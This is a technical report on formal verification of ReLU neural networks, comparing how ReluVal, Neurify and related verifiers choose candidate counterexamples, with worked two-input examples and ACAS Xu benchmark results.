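# Choosing candidate counterexamples in neural network verification: symbolic bounds or the centre of the input box

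## What a verifier does when it cannot prove a property

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained network obeys a stated property for every input in a given region. When a proof attempt fails, most verifiers also run the network on a few inputs, looking for one that breaks the property. Verifiers choose these inputs in different ways. ReluVal (2018) tries the centre of the region, while DPNeurifyFV (2022) tries the input at which its own estimate of the network's output most violates the property.

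### The property as a maximisation

Each layer of a feedforward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. In most of the verification literature that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A neuron is active when its input z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Verification is difficult only because neurons can switch between these two states, since the whole network is a linear function of its inputs as long as none of them do.

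The region of interest is usually an input box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input dimension. The property is a condition on the outputs, and it helps to reduce it to one number. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this when the outputs y must satisfy several linear inequalities Cy ≤ d. One appends a last layer that computes the largest entry of Cy − d. That entry is the violation value v(x) of the input x, and the property holds on the box if v(x) ≤ 0 everywhere in it. For an image classifier that should keep its answer under small changes to the pixels, v(x) is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one.

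Verification then becomes an optimisation problem, which Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, write in this form:

maximise v(x) over all x in the input box.

The maximum violation value over the input box is v\*. A counterexample is an input in the box at which running the network gives a positive violation value, so one exists only if v\* is above 0. In that case, the input that attains v\* is a counterexample. Some authors minimise a safety margin instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

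Computing v\* exactly is hard in general. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input satisfying given linear constraints is NP-complete, by building small groups of ReLU neurons that evaluate the clauses of a logical formula. In the same proof they observe, more importantly for this report, that a supposed counterexample can be checked by running the network on it once, even though finding one may take exponential time.

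### An upper bound and a tested input

Since v\* itself is out of reach, a verifier works with one number above it and one below it.

The upper bound on v\* comes from a relaxation. The verifier replaces the network with a simpler function that is at least v everywhere in the box, and maximises that function instead. If this maximum is 0 or less, so is v\*, and the property holds. The lower bound comes from running the real network on some input x in the box. Since v\* is at least v(x), the property fails if v(x) is positive, and x is a counterexample.

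If the maximum violation of the relaxed function is positive, the verifier cannot conclude that the property holds or that it is violated, because the maximum may be positive only because the relaxation is loose. The input at which the relaxed function peaks is only a candidate counterexample, and it is spurious if the network respects the property when the verifier runs it on that input. A negative violation value at a tested input shows that the property holds there, but does not establish that it holds at neighbouring inputs. When the upper bound is positive and no tested input has violated the property, the result is inconclusive. Liu and colleagues' survey accordingly allows a verifier three answers: holds, violated and unknown.

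The relaxation must be correct, or the proof is invalid. The tested input needs less care, and a rule of thumb is good enough for choosing it, because any point in the box gives a valid bound, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. A bad candidate wastes one run of the network but never makes the answer wrong. Designers can therefore choose candidates however they like, and several have treated the choice as a detail.

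### Symbolic bounds

Interval arithmetic, the simplest relaxation, computes a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, layer by layer. It is fast, but its bounds are often far too loose. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ReluVal, illustrates this with a toy steering network. A distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5 feed two hidden neurons, which compute 2x + 3y and x + y. The output is the first minus the second, and the property requires it to stay at or below 20. The first neuron ranges over [11, 27] and the second over [5, 11], so interval arithmetic gives the output an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22. But no single input produces both values, because the first neuron reaches 27 only when x = 6 and y = 5, while the second reaches 5 only when x = 4 and y = 1.

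A verifier can avoid this by carrying formulas through the network instead of numbers. In the toy network, the output is (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y, which cannot exceed 16, so the property holds. A symbolic bound is a linear function of the network's inputs that is at least the true value everywhere in the box (an upper bound) or at most the true value everywhere in the box (a lower bound).

To take a pair of symbolic bounds through a layer, the verifier separates the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻:

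new upper bound = W⁺ · (upper bound) + W⁻ · (lower bound) + b

new lower bound = W⁺ · (lower bound) + W⁻ · (upper bound) + b

The bounds swap for negative weights because −a is largest when a is smallest. This step adds no error of its own, and terms in the same input can cancel, as they partly did in the steering example.

The ReLU is where error enters. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active and the bounds pass through unchanged; if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive and its output is 0. If l is negative and u positive the neuron is unstable, and no single linear formula describes its output. The verifier then uses the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

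ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU bends upwards, so this line never passes below it. A common lower bound, which Kern and colleagues also use, is the line 0 when u is smaller than |l| and the line z otherwise, because this choice encloses less area.

The relaxation gap is the difference between the symbolic bound and the network's true value at a given input. For the upper line above a single neuron, the gap is zero at z = l and z = u and largest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l). The gap therefore varies greatly across the box. In a deep network, the gaps of many unstable neurons accumulate through the layers, so the bounds loosen with depth.

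At the output, the verifier converts the symbolic bound into a number, a step called concretisation. For an upper bound, it sets each input variable to its upper limit if the variable's coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. Because the bound is linear and each variable appears in it once, this gives the bound's exact maximum over the input box. These values also define a point, normally a corner of the box, where that maximum occurs. The verifier finds this point, called the symbolic maximiser, whether or not it goes on to use it.

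### An example with two inputs

Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and a single neuron:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let the property be f ≤ 0.5, so that v(x) = f(x) − 0.5. The neuron's input z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is smallest at (−1, −1), where it equals −3, and largest at (1, 1), where it equals 1. The neuron is unstable, with l = −3 and u = 1, and the line above it gives

f(x) ≤ (z + 3)/4 = 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2).

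Both coefficients are positive, so concretisation sets both inputs to 1 and returns 0.25 × 4 = 1. The upper bound on v is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above 0, so the proof fails.

The verifier can now run the network at an input such as (1, 0), where the neuron's input is 0, f is 0, and v is −0.5. The bounds on v\* are now −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves the property unsettled. In a network this small, we can see directly that f exceeds 0.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The counterexamples fill a triangle at the corner (1, 1) that takes up one thirty-second of the box, so an input drawn at random would land in it about 3% of the time.

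### Branch and bound

When the bounds do not settle a problem, the usual response is to cut it into parts and bound each part separately. Parts are smaller, fewer neurons are unstable in them, and the relaxation is tighter. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers, which their designers had described in quite different terms, all follow this scheme of branch and bound. With the sign convention used here it runs as follows:

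1. Pick an unsettled part of the problem and split it.
2. For each new part, compute an upper bound on v. If the bound is 0 or less, the property holds there, and the verifier discards the part.
3. Test an input from each part that remains. If its violation value is positive, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise put the part back among the unsettled ones and repeat.

The run ends with a proof when no unsettled parts remain. This scheme is still standard. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools at the field's annual contest are converging on branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

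Verifiers commonly split the problem in one of two ways. Input splitting cuts the box in two along one of its dimensions. This can help even with plain interval arithmetic. In Wang and colleagues' steering network, a cut at y = 3 gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20] for the two halves, which proves a property that could not be proved when the upper bound was 22. Neuron splitting keeps the box whole and treats an unstable neuron as active in one part and inactive in the other. Each part then has an extra linear constraint on the inputs and one fewer source of relaxation gap.

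Whether splitting the input box or splitting neurons works better depends mostly on the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that cutting every side of a box into N equal pieces leaves an overestimate of at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the box and L is a constant that limits how fast the computed range can grow with that width. But with d inputs, this produces Nᵈ boxes. Ten pieces per side give 100,000 boxes for five inputs, and far too many to check for an image with hundreds of pixels. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate on large networks, for which they developed a rule for choosing neurons to split. Neuron splitting can also grow exponentially, since n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states.

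The two-input example shows what happens when a verifier splits without testing anything. Bisect the box, alternating between x₁ and x₂, and always continue with the part that remains unsettled. After four bisections the parts are these:

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Neuron's input z | Upper bound on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−3, 0] | 0 | holds |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−2, 0] | 0 | holds |
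| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 0.5] | 0.5 | holds |
| [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | holds |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1] | 1 | unsettled |

In the last box the neuron is no longer unstable and the upper bound is exact, but it is still 1. Every further bisection leaves one box that contains the corner (1, 1), and since f equals 1 there, no correct upper bound on that box can fall to 0.5. A verifier that computed only upper bounds would keep bisecting forever. One that also concretised its lower bounds would stop at the seventh bisection, when it reached the box [0.875, 1] × [0.75, 1], in which f is at least 0.625 everywhere. Every point in that box is a counterexample, and finding any one of them would have disproved the property much earlier.

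Neuron splitting does not avoid this problem. If the neuron is inactive, f is 0, and if it is active, f is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has a maximum of 1. One split therefore removes the relaxation gap from both parts, but the active part still has a positive upper bound, and the verifier has to run the network on an input from that part to confirm a counterexample.

On a safe instance, a problem with no counterexample, tighter bounds eventually end the search as long as v\* is strictly below 0. On a violated instance, no amount of splitting can prove the property on the part that contains the worst input. The search then ends when a tested input proves to be a counterexample, or when the parts become so simple that the bounds themselves expose the violation. Bunel and colleagues noted that Planet, a 2017 verifier by Ehlers that fixes neurons as active or inactive one after another, returned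 a counterexample only once it had fixed every neuron. It had no heuristic search for a violating input, which might have let it stop early.

### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Much of the evidence on candidate choice comes from one set of networks, built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a collision avoidance system. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was uncomfortably large for certified avionics hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues turned those networks into a verification benchmark in 2017.

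There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 5 inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each also has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 neurons in all. The 5 outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

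The benchmark has ten properties. Property 1 requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold, so v(x) is that score minus the threshold. Property 2 covers a similar situation and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. Here v(x) is the "clear of conflict" score minus the highest of the other four scores, which is positive only if "clear of conflict" scores highest. Properties 3 and 4 place the intruder directly ahead and forbid the advice "clear of conflict". Researchers check these four properties on all 45 networks and the remaining six on one network each, which makes 186 instances.

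Both kinds of instance occur. Katz and colleagues found property 2 violated on 35 networks, which the experts later judged acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. They also found a counterexample to property 8 that exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which they expected retraining to remove. Their verifier, Reluplex, took about four and a half days of computing to prove property 1 for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. The benchmark was still in use a year later, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the fastest tools needed less than two seconds for many of the safe instances.

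ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so input splitting suits it unusually well. Results on ACAS Xu may therefore not carry over to image classifiers.

### Running the network on the candidate

A candidate counts as a counterexample only after the real network has produced a positive violation value on it. This check would be nearly a formality in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of operations can affect the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that in double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in the first addition, but gives 1 if the subtraction is done first.

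Reluplex searched for counterexamples by adjusting the values of all the network's variables until every constraint held, using floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and reset the computation if the error exceeded one millionth. They wrote that these safeguards did not guarantee correctness. Wang and colleagues later found that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false and traced them to rounding. They therefore dropped two networks from their comparison, because neither had a real counterexample.

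Their example is a neuron whose output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. At seven decimal places, both limits become 0. If the next weight is 1,000, the correct range is 0.00001 to 0.00002, but the computer still has 0. ReluVal therefore rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, also rounds outward at each operation. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), this mode runs only on ordinary processors, and users can switch it off for speed.

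If a verifier tests its candidates, rounding errors in the bounds cannot create a false counterexample; at worst, they lead it to test a useless input. They can, however, produce false proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a systematic search that found inputs contradicting a complete verifier's claims of robustness. If rounding moves an upper bound to the wrong side of 0, the verifier discards the box without testing any input, so the choice of candidate cannot prevent the error.

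Running the network is a floating-point computation, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) treats rounding there separately from rounding inside the verifier. This difference mattered in the 2025 competition, whose rules put the burden of proof on the tool that claimed a violation. The organisers ignored the outputs the tools supplied and recomputed them for every submitted input with one standard program, onnxruntime. Some inputs violated the property on the machine that found them but not on the one that checked them. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one requiring a strict violation and one allowing a tolerance of one millionth. Under the looser test, NeuralSAT, the runner-up, went from 5 wrong results to 17, and CORA, in fourth place, went from 2 to 20. Each tool's count of instances proved safe fell by the same number.

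## ReluVal (2018): testing the centre of each box

Wang and colleagues presented ReluVal at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2018. Earlier tools that could prove properties of neural networks, such as Reluplex, relied on logic solvers, whose speed limited the problems the tools could handle. ReluVal uses symbolic bounds and input splitting instead. It took about four hours in total to settle ACAS Xu property 1 on all 45 networks.

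### The loop

ReluVal follows the branch-and-bound scheme described earlier. If the bounds are inconclusive for a box, it runs the network on an input from that box. If that input is not a counterexample, ReluVal bisects the box along its most influential input dimension. If it reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds, it reports a timeout.

Wang and colleagues say little about which input to test. Their overview of the loop describes sampling a few points at random. Their detailed account adds, in a parenthesis, that the current default is the middle point of each range, but gives no argument for it. Liu and colleagues, who reimplemented ReluVal for their survey, note that both the original code and their own check only the middle point, and they call this a heuristic. Testing the centre takes little computation, with one average per input dimension and one run of the network, and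 it doesn't use the symbolic bounds.

The choice of where to cut received more thought. While it computes the bounds, ReluVal records the possible slopes of each ReLU: exactly 0 if the neuron is inactive throughout the box, exactly 1 if it is active throughout, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is unstable. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying these slopes by the weights of each layer in interval arithmetic. This gives a range for each input that contains every value the output's partial derivative can take in the box. The smear value of an input is the largest absolute value in that range times the width of the box along that input:

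smear value = (largest possible |slope|) × (width)

ReluVal bisects the input with the largest smear value, which is the upper bound on the input's slope multiplied by its width. For example, it would bisect an input with a slope of up to 1 and a width of 1 before one with a slope of up to 3 and a width of 0.1, because their smear values are 1 and 0.3. Compared with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order, this rule reduced the average depth of the bisections by about 11% and the running time by 96%. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each extra level of bisection can double the number of boxes.

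### The centre rule on the two-input example

The example from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the property f ≤ 0.5, shows how the centre rule behaves when the counterexamples lie in a corner. Both inputs have the same slope, so the smear rule always cuts the longer side, alternating between x₁ and x₂. After each cut, the run below continues with the half nearer (1, 1).

| Bisections | Box (x₁ × x₂) | Centre | f at the centre | Share of the box that violates |
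|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/32 |
| 1 | [0, 1] × [−1, 1] | (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1/16 |
| 2 | [0, 1] × [0, 1] | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1/4 |
| 4 | [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1] | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 5 | [0.75, 1] × [0.5, 1] | (0.875, 0.75) | 0.625 | 3/4 |

The first counterexample appears after five bisections, at (0.875, 0.75). The centre before it gives exactly 0.5, which the property allows. (A near miss of this kind would still have earned full points at the 2026 competition. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers accepted outputs within 0.0001 of a violation, but did not let such a result count against another tool's proof.)

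The last column shows the reason for the delay. The violating inputs lie on one side of the straight line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. Because a box is symmetric about its centre, the side of the line that contains the centre also contains more than half of the box. The centre can therefore violate this property only once more than half of the box does. A random input can violate it from the start, with a probability of about 3% in the first box and 50% after four bisections.

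At each of the first four bisections, the bounds prove the property on one half, so the verifier only has to search the other. At the fifth, both halves contain counterexamples. If the verifier went into the other half, [0.5, 0.75] × [0.5, 1], it would not find one until the seventh bisection, at (0.6875, 0.875). Liu and colleagues' version searches depth first by default, while the original distributes boxes among parallel threads, so in practice the delay also depends on the order in which the boxes are processed.

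Testing the centre of each box finds a violation no later than the bounds do. If the lower bounds show that every input in a box violates the property, then the centre of that box violates it too. In this example, the lower bounds would show this at the seventh bisection.

### Inputs that push the output in one direction

This run leaves out one of ReluVal's optimisations, which would have ended it sooner. The slope ranges that ReluVal computes to decide where to cut sometimes show that the output can only rise, or only fall, as an input increases, which Wang and colleagues call monotonicity. An intermediate value of that input can then break the property only if one of its two limits does too. ReluVal therefore replaces the input's range with those two limits instead of bisecting it. If all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network were monotonic in some box, only the box's 32 corners would be left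 to test.

In the example, the slope of f with respect to either input lies between 0 and 1 throughout the first box. The function never decreases, so testing the limits finds (1, 1), where f is 1, before any bisection. Wang and colleagues state the condition more strictly, requiring slopes that are always positive or always negative. Under that condition, the shortcut first applies after four bisections, on the box [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], where the neuron is always active and both slopes are exactly 1. It finds (1, 1) one bisection before the centre rule finds a counterexample.

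The shortcut is an early case of a verifier using information from its bounds to choose which inputs to test. It helps mostly in small boxes, because each unstable neuron contributes a slope anywhere between 0 and 1, and in a large box with many such neurons the slope ranges tend to include both signs. The shortcut also relies on a violation depending on one output crossing a threshold, but ACAS Xu property 2 is violated only if the "clear of conflict" score is higher than four other scores at once. As an input increases, the lead over one of these scores may grow while the lead over another shrinks. The smallest of the four leads can then peak between the input's two limits, so testing only those limits could miss a violation.

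The measured gain was modest. Monotonicity reduced the average running time by about 17% and the average depth by only half a percent.

### Why ReluVal's bounds would be a poor guide

ReluVal already has a symbolic upper bound for every box, so it could have tested the input where that bound is largest. In many boxes this would not have worked well because of how ReluVal treats unstable neurons.

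The previous section bounded an unstable neuron from above with a straight line, which is still a formula in the inputs, but ReluVal uses constants. If the neuron's input z can range from l to u, the lower bound becomes 0 and the upper bound becomes u. Liu and colleagues describe the input dependencies as "thrown away". *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), the ReluVal group's next paper, calls this step naive concretisation and replaces it. ReluVal makes one exception in deeper layers, where a neuron has separate upper and lower formulas. It keeps the upper formula if its value cannot go below 0 in the box. In the first hidden layer the two formulas are identical, so every unstable neuron there loses its upper formula.

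In the two-input example, the straight line gives the upper bound 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2) on the first box, while ReluVal's constant gives 1. Both bounds have a maximum of 1 over the box, so neither is better for proving the property. But the straight line reaches its maximum only at (1, 1), which is a counterexample. ReluVal's bound is the same at every input in the box, so it gives no reason to prefer one input to another.

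A bound that keeps only some of the inputs can be worse, because it may favour the wrong side of the box. Suppose the network has a second neuron and computes

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 · ReLU(x₁ + 2),

with the same limit of 0.5. The second neuron is active everywhere in the box. At (1, 1), g is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, a violation. ReluVal replaces the first neuron with 1 and keeps the formula for the second, which gives

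g(x) ≤ 1 − 0.1(x₁ + 2) = 0.8 − 0.1x₁.

This bound is largest at x₁ = −1. On that edge of the box, the first neuron is inactive and g is −0.1 for every x₂, so the verifier would test an input far from any counterexample. With the straight line for the first neuron, the bound is 0.15x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.3, which is largest at (1, 1).

The problem becomes less severe as the boxes shrink and fewer neurons are unstable. In the original example, ReluVal recovers the exact formula x₁ + x₂ − 1 on [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], after four bisections. Testing the maximiser of that formula would again have found (1, 1) one bisection before the centre rule succeeded. But on larger boxes, where finding a counterexample early would save the most work, the centre was a reasonable choice for a verifier with these bounds.

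### Comparison with a gradient attack

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack on 40 violated instances on ACAS Xu networks. The attack starts from a given input and changes it step by step to reduce a loss function designed for finding misclassified inputs. The result depends heavily on the starting input, so Wang and colleagues ran the attack from several random ones.

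| Random starts | Found by the attack, of 40 | Found by ReluVal, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 17 | 40 |
| 40 | 21 | 40 |
| 50 | 24 | 40 |

ReluVal's perfect score is weak evidence for the centre rule. A verifier that keeps splitting will disprove any violated property if it has enough time, whichever input it tests in each box, and Wang and colleagues did not try a different input for comparison. The table also gives the number of violations found but not the running times. ReluVal could be slow, averaging nearly an hour per network on property 2. The attack was still improving at 50 starts, since the last ten had added three instances.

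The attack's low scores show that this gradient search, with up to 50 starts, was unreliable on these networks, but not that violations on ACAS Xu are hard to find without bounds. Das, Mohalik and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, searched the same 45 networks using neither bounds nor gradients. Their method draws 150 random inputs from the box and ranks them by the output that matters for the property. For property 2, this is the "clear of conflict" score, which the method tries to raise. It then picks one of the best inputs and one input dimension at random, narrows the box along that dimension to exclude the worse inputs, and samples again. Each run stops at a violation, after 60 seconds, or when every side of the box is shorter than one millionth.

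This search found a counterexample in every instance that nnenum, a complete verifier, had reported as violated, including 43 of the 45 networks for property 2. For one of those networks, it took half a second on average, compared with 50 seconds for nnenum. Its success still depended partly on chance, and Das and colleagues repeated it 100 times per instance, listing times only for instances in which more than 90 runs succeeded.

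Like ReluVal, their method looks for counterexamples in smaller and smaller boxes. ReluVal discards part of a box only after proving that it contains no counterexample, whereas Das and colleagues' search discards a part because the inputs sampled there looked unpromising. This makes their search fast, but it can discard a part that contains a counterexample, and it can never prove that a property holds.

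Several current verifiers combine the two approaches. SuperSimple, a minimal tool entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline, runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds. NNV starts with a fixed number of samples. Agate runs an attack in parallel with interval bounds and input splitting, so its verification part is close to ReluVal's original design.

### Delayed and missed discoveries

If the centre of a box is not a counterexample, ReluVal splits the box in two and tests the centre of each half. A test that misses a counterexample therefore usually only delays its discovery, whereas a gradient attack ends once it has failed from every starting point.

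If a box contains a counterexample, testing centres will eventually find one unless ReluVal first runs out of time or reaches its limit on bisections. ReluVal never discards such a box, because a correct upper bound on its violation value is always positive. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so inputs close enough to a counterexample also have positive violation values. If the verifier keeps cutting the box around that counterexample, the box eventually becomes so small that every input in it, including the centre, is a counterexample. How soon a centre test succeeds depends on the width of the box and how steeply the violation value changes across it.

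The delay can be long even with five inputs. ACAS Xu property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn, and its input box covers every angle and nearly every distance and speed. The network that researchers test it on violates the property. ReluVal needed 9,240 seconds, over two and a half hours, to reach that result on a 16-core server. Das and colleagues' search found a counterexample on a laptop processor with a limit of 60 seconds per run. Not all of that difference comes from the choice of centres, since ReluVal also had to compute bounds for each box and could have spent much of its time in parts of the input box without counterexamples. But the run would have ended as soon as ReluVal tested an input that violated the property.

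With only one free input, the centre rule leaves almost nothing undecided. ReluVal can continue after the first counterexample and sort the whole box into safe and violating parts. Wang and colleagues used this option on one ACAS Xu network, fixing both angles and both speeds and letting the distance to the intruder vary from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal proved 163,915 small intervals safe, found a counterexample in 98,229 others and left one undecided. All the counterexamples lay at distances above about 6,402.

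At the other extreme, images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so halving a box once along every side takes 784 bisections in a row. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when it could change by at most 2. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal always timed out with changes of 5 or more. In boxes of that size, it can test only a tiny fraction of the centres it would need to, so it is unlikely to find a counterexample if none of the first few centres is one.

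## Neurify (2018): testing the solution of a linear program

Wang and colleagues published Neurify in December 2018, four months after ReluVal. It bounds unstable neurons with sloped lines instead of constants, splits neurons instead of the input box, and tests inputs from a linear solver instead of the centres of boxes. These changes depend on one another. With sloped lines, the output bound varies across the box and can be used to choose between inputs. Splitting neurons adds constraints that require a solver.

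### Sloped lines for unstable neurons

Beyond the first hidden layer, a verifier usually has two formulas for a neuron's input, a lower formula L(x) and an upper formula U(x). Neurify computes the range of each over the box and relaxes a formula only if it can take both signs. If l and u are the ends of that formula's range, the neuron's output has these bounds:

upper bound = u(U(x) − l)/(u − l)

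lower bound = u · L(x)/(u − l)

The upper bound is the line from the opening section that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower bound is a line through the origin. Wang and colleagues prove that both lines stay within −ul/(u − l) of the ReLU, and that no other straight line has a smaller maximum error. ReluVal's constant can be off by u, which is always more than −ul/(u − l).

In the two-input example, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1. Neurify bounds the output below by 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and above by 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2), which reduces the largest error of the upper bound from 1 to 0.75. The lower bound is not always an improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that it can drop below 0, although a ReLU's output is never negative. Here the bound is negative on seven eighths of the box, where ReluVal's constant 0 is tighter.

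Wang and colleagues report that the sloped bounds cut overestimation over whole networks by 59.64% on average compared with ReluVal's. On three MNIST networks, the output ranges were on average 51% to 56% narrower than with what they call naive interval arithmetic.

Neurify's code used looser bounds than those in the paper. Brix and Noll (2020), who partially reimplemented Neurify as *Debona*, report that the original code keeps a neuron's two bounds parallel. It takes l from the lower formula L(x) and u from the upper formula U(x), and uses the resulting slope for both bounds. Suppose L(x) ranges from −3 to 1 and U(x) from −1 to 3. The published upper line has a slope of 0.75 and an error of at most 0.75, while the code's upper line has a slope of 0.5 and an error of up to 1.5.

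### The search for a candidate

Suppose an image classifier should score class t above class o. The violation value is the score of o minus the score of t, so its symbolic upper bound is the upper formula of o minus the lower formula of t. Neurify looks for an input that meets all of these constraints:

- the symbolic upper bound on the violation value is above 0;
- every input variable lies within its limits;
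- every neuron that Neurify has already split has an input above 0 in the active part, or at most 0 in the inactive part.

All of these are linear in the network's inputs, so a standard linear solver can decide whether such an input exists. Neurify normally uses one called lp_solve. Each round runs as follows:

1. Compute symbolic bounds for the current part of the problem, with no relaxation for the neurons already split.
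2. Pass the constraints to the solver.
3. If they have no solution, the property holds on this part, and Neurify discards it.
4. If the solver returns an input, run the network on it and stop if it is a counterexample.
5. If the candidate is spurious, split another unstable neuron, preferring one with a large influence on the output, and repeat for both parts.

Once Neurify has split every unstable neuron in a part, the bounds there are exact, so the search always ends given enough time.

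In the two-input example, the property f ≤ 0.5 gives the constraint 0.25(x₁ + x₂ + 2) > 0.5, or x₁ + x₂ > 0. This rules out half of the box, and counterexamples make up one sixteenth of what remains. ReluVal's bound is constant, so it would rule out nothing, and the solver could return any point in the box. A linear program can produce an informative candidate only if the bounds still depend on the inputs.

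If the solver returns (1, 1), the search ends. If it returns (1, −0.5), where f is 0, Neurify splits the neuron. The constraints have no solution when the neuron is inactive. When it is active, the bound is exact, so every input with x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0.5 is a counterexample. Neurify therefore needs at most one split, compared with five bisections for the centre rule. This comparison favours Neurify because the network has only one neuron to split.

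### Any solution or the worst one

Both (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) satisfy the solver's constraints. Wang and colleagues write the problem as a satisfiability check and specify nothing to maximise, so the solver may return any input that meets the constraints. Linear solvers often return a corner of the allowed region, but this may not help, because they generally treat "above 0" as "at least 0". That makes (1, −1) and (−1, 1) corners too, and f is 0 at both.

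A candidate is a counterexample only if the symbolic bound at that point exceeds 0 by more than the relaxation gap. The bound may be barely positive at an arbitrary solution. Choosing the maximiser makes the bound as high as possible, although the gap may also be larger there.

Later accounts of Neurify describe this check differently. Liu and colleagues restate it as a maximisation. Their code maximises the symbolic bound for each output constraint in turn, runs the network on each resulting input, and uses the constraint with the largest maximum to decide which neuron to split. This does not affect proofs, because a maximum of 0 or less means that no input satisfies the original constraints, but it can produce a different candidate. Kern and colleagues also describe Neurify as testing the maximiser, probably because they built their own tool on Liu and colleagues' code.

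By contrast, Henriksen's *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2019) describes a satisfiability call, as the original paper does. Neurify's code may still have maximised something that the paper leaves out, since the code's bounds also differed from the published ones. But the published method tests a feasible input, which is not necessarily the worst one.

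Asking for any solution helps when a violation requires several conditions at once. A violation of ACAS Xu property 2, for example, requires the "clear of conflict" score to be higher than every other score. A solver can impose all of these conditions together, whereas an input that maximises the lead over one score may leave "clear of conflict" below another.

### Why neuron splitting needs a solver

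On a box, concretisation finds the maximum of a linear bound without any search, because it can set each input separately.

Splitting a neuron removes this independence. For example, on the box where both inputs run from −1 to 1, the bound x₁ + 2x₂ is largest at (1, 1). Suppose Neurify has split a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ − 1 and is examining the inactive case, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This constraint excludes (1, 1), and the new maximiser is (0, 1), which is not a corner of the box. The best value of x₁ now depends on x₂, so the verifier cannot choose the inputs' values one at a time.

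Kern and colleagues observe that when no neurons are split, the linear program reduces to the symbolic bound on the box. In that case, their verifier DPNeurifyFV takes the maximiser directly from concretisation. For some properties, Neurify needs a solver even before it splits any neurons. A limit on the total change across all pixels adds linear constraints that tie the inputs together, and a limit on the Euclidean distance adds a quadratic constraint, for which Wang and colleagues switched to Gurobi.

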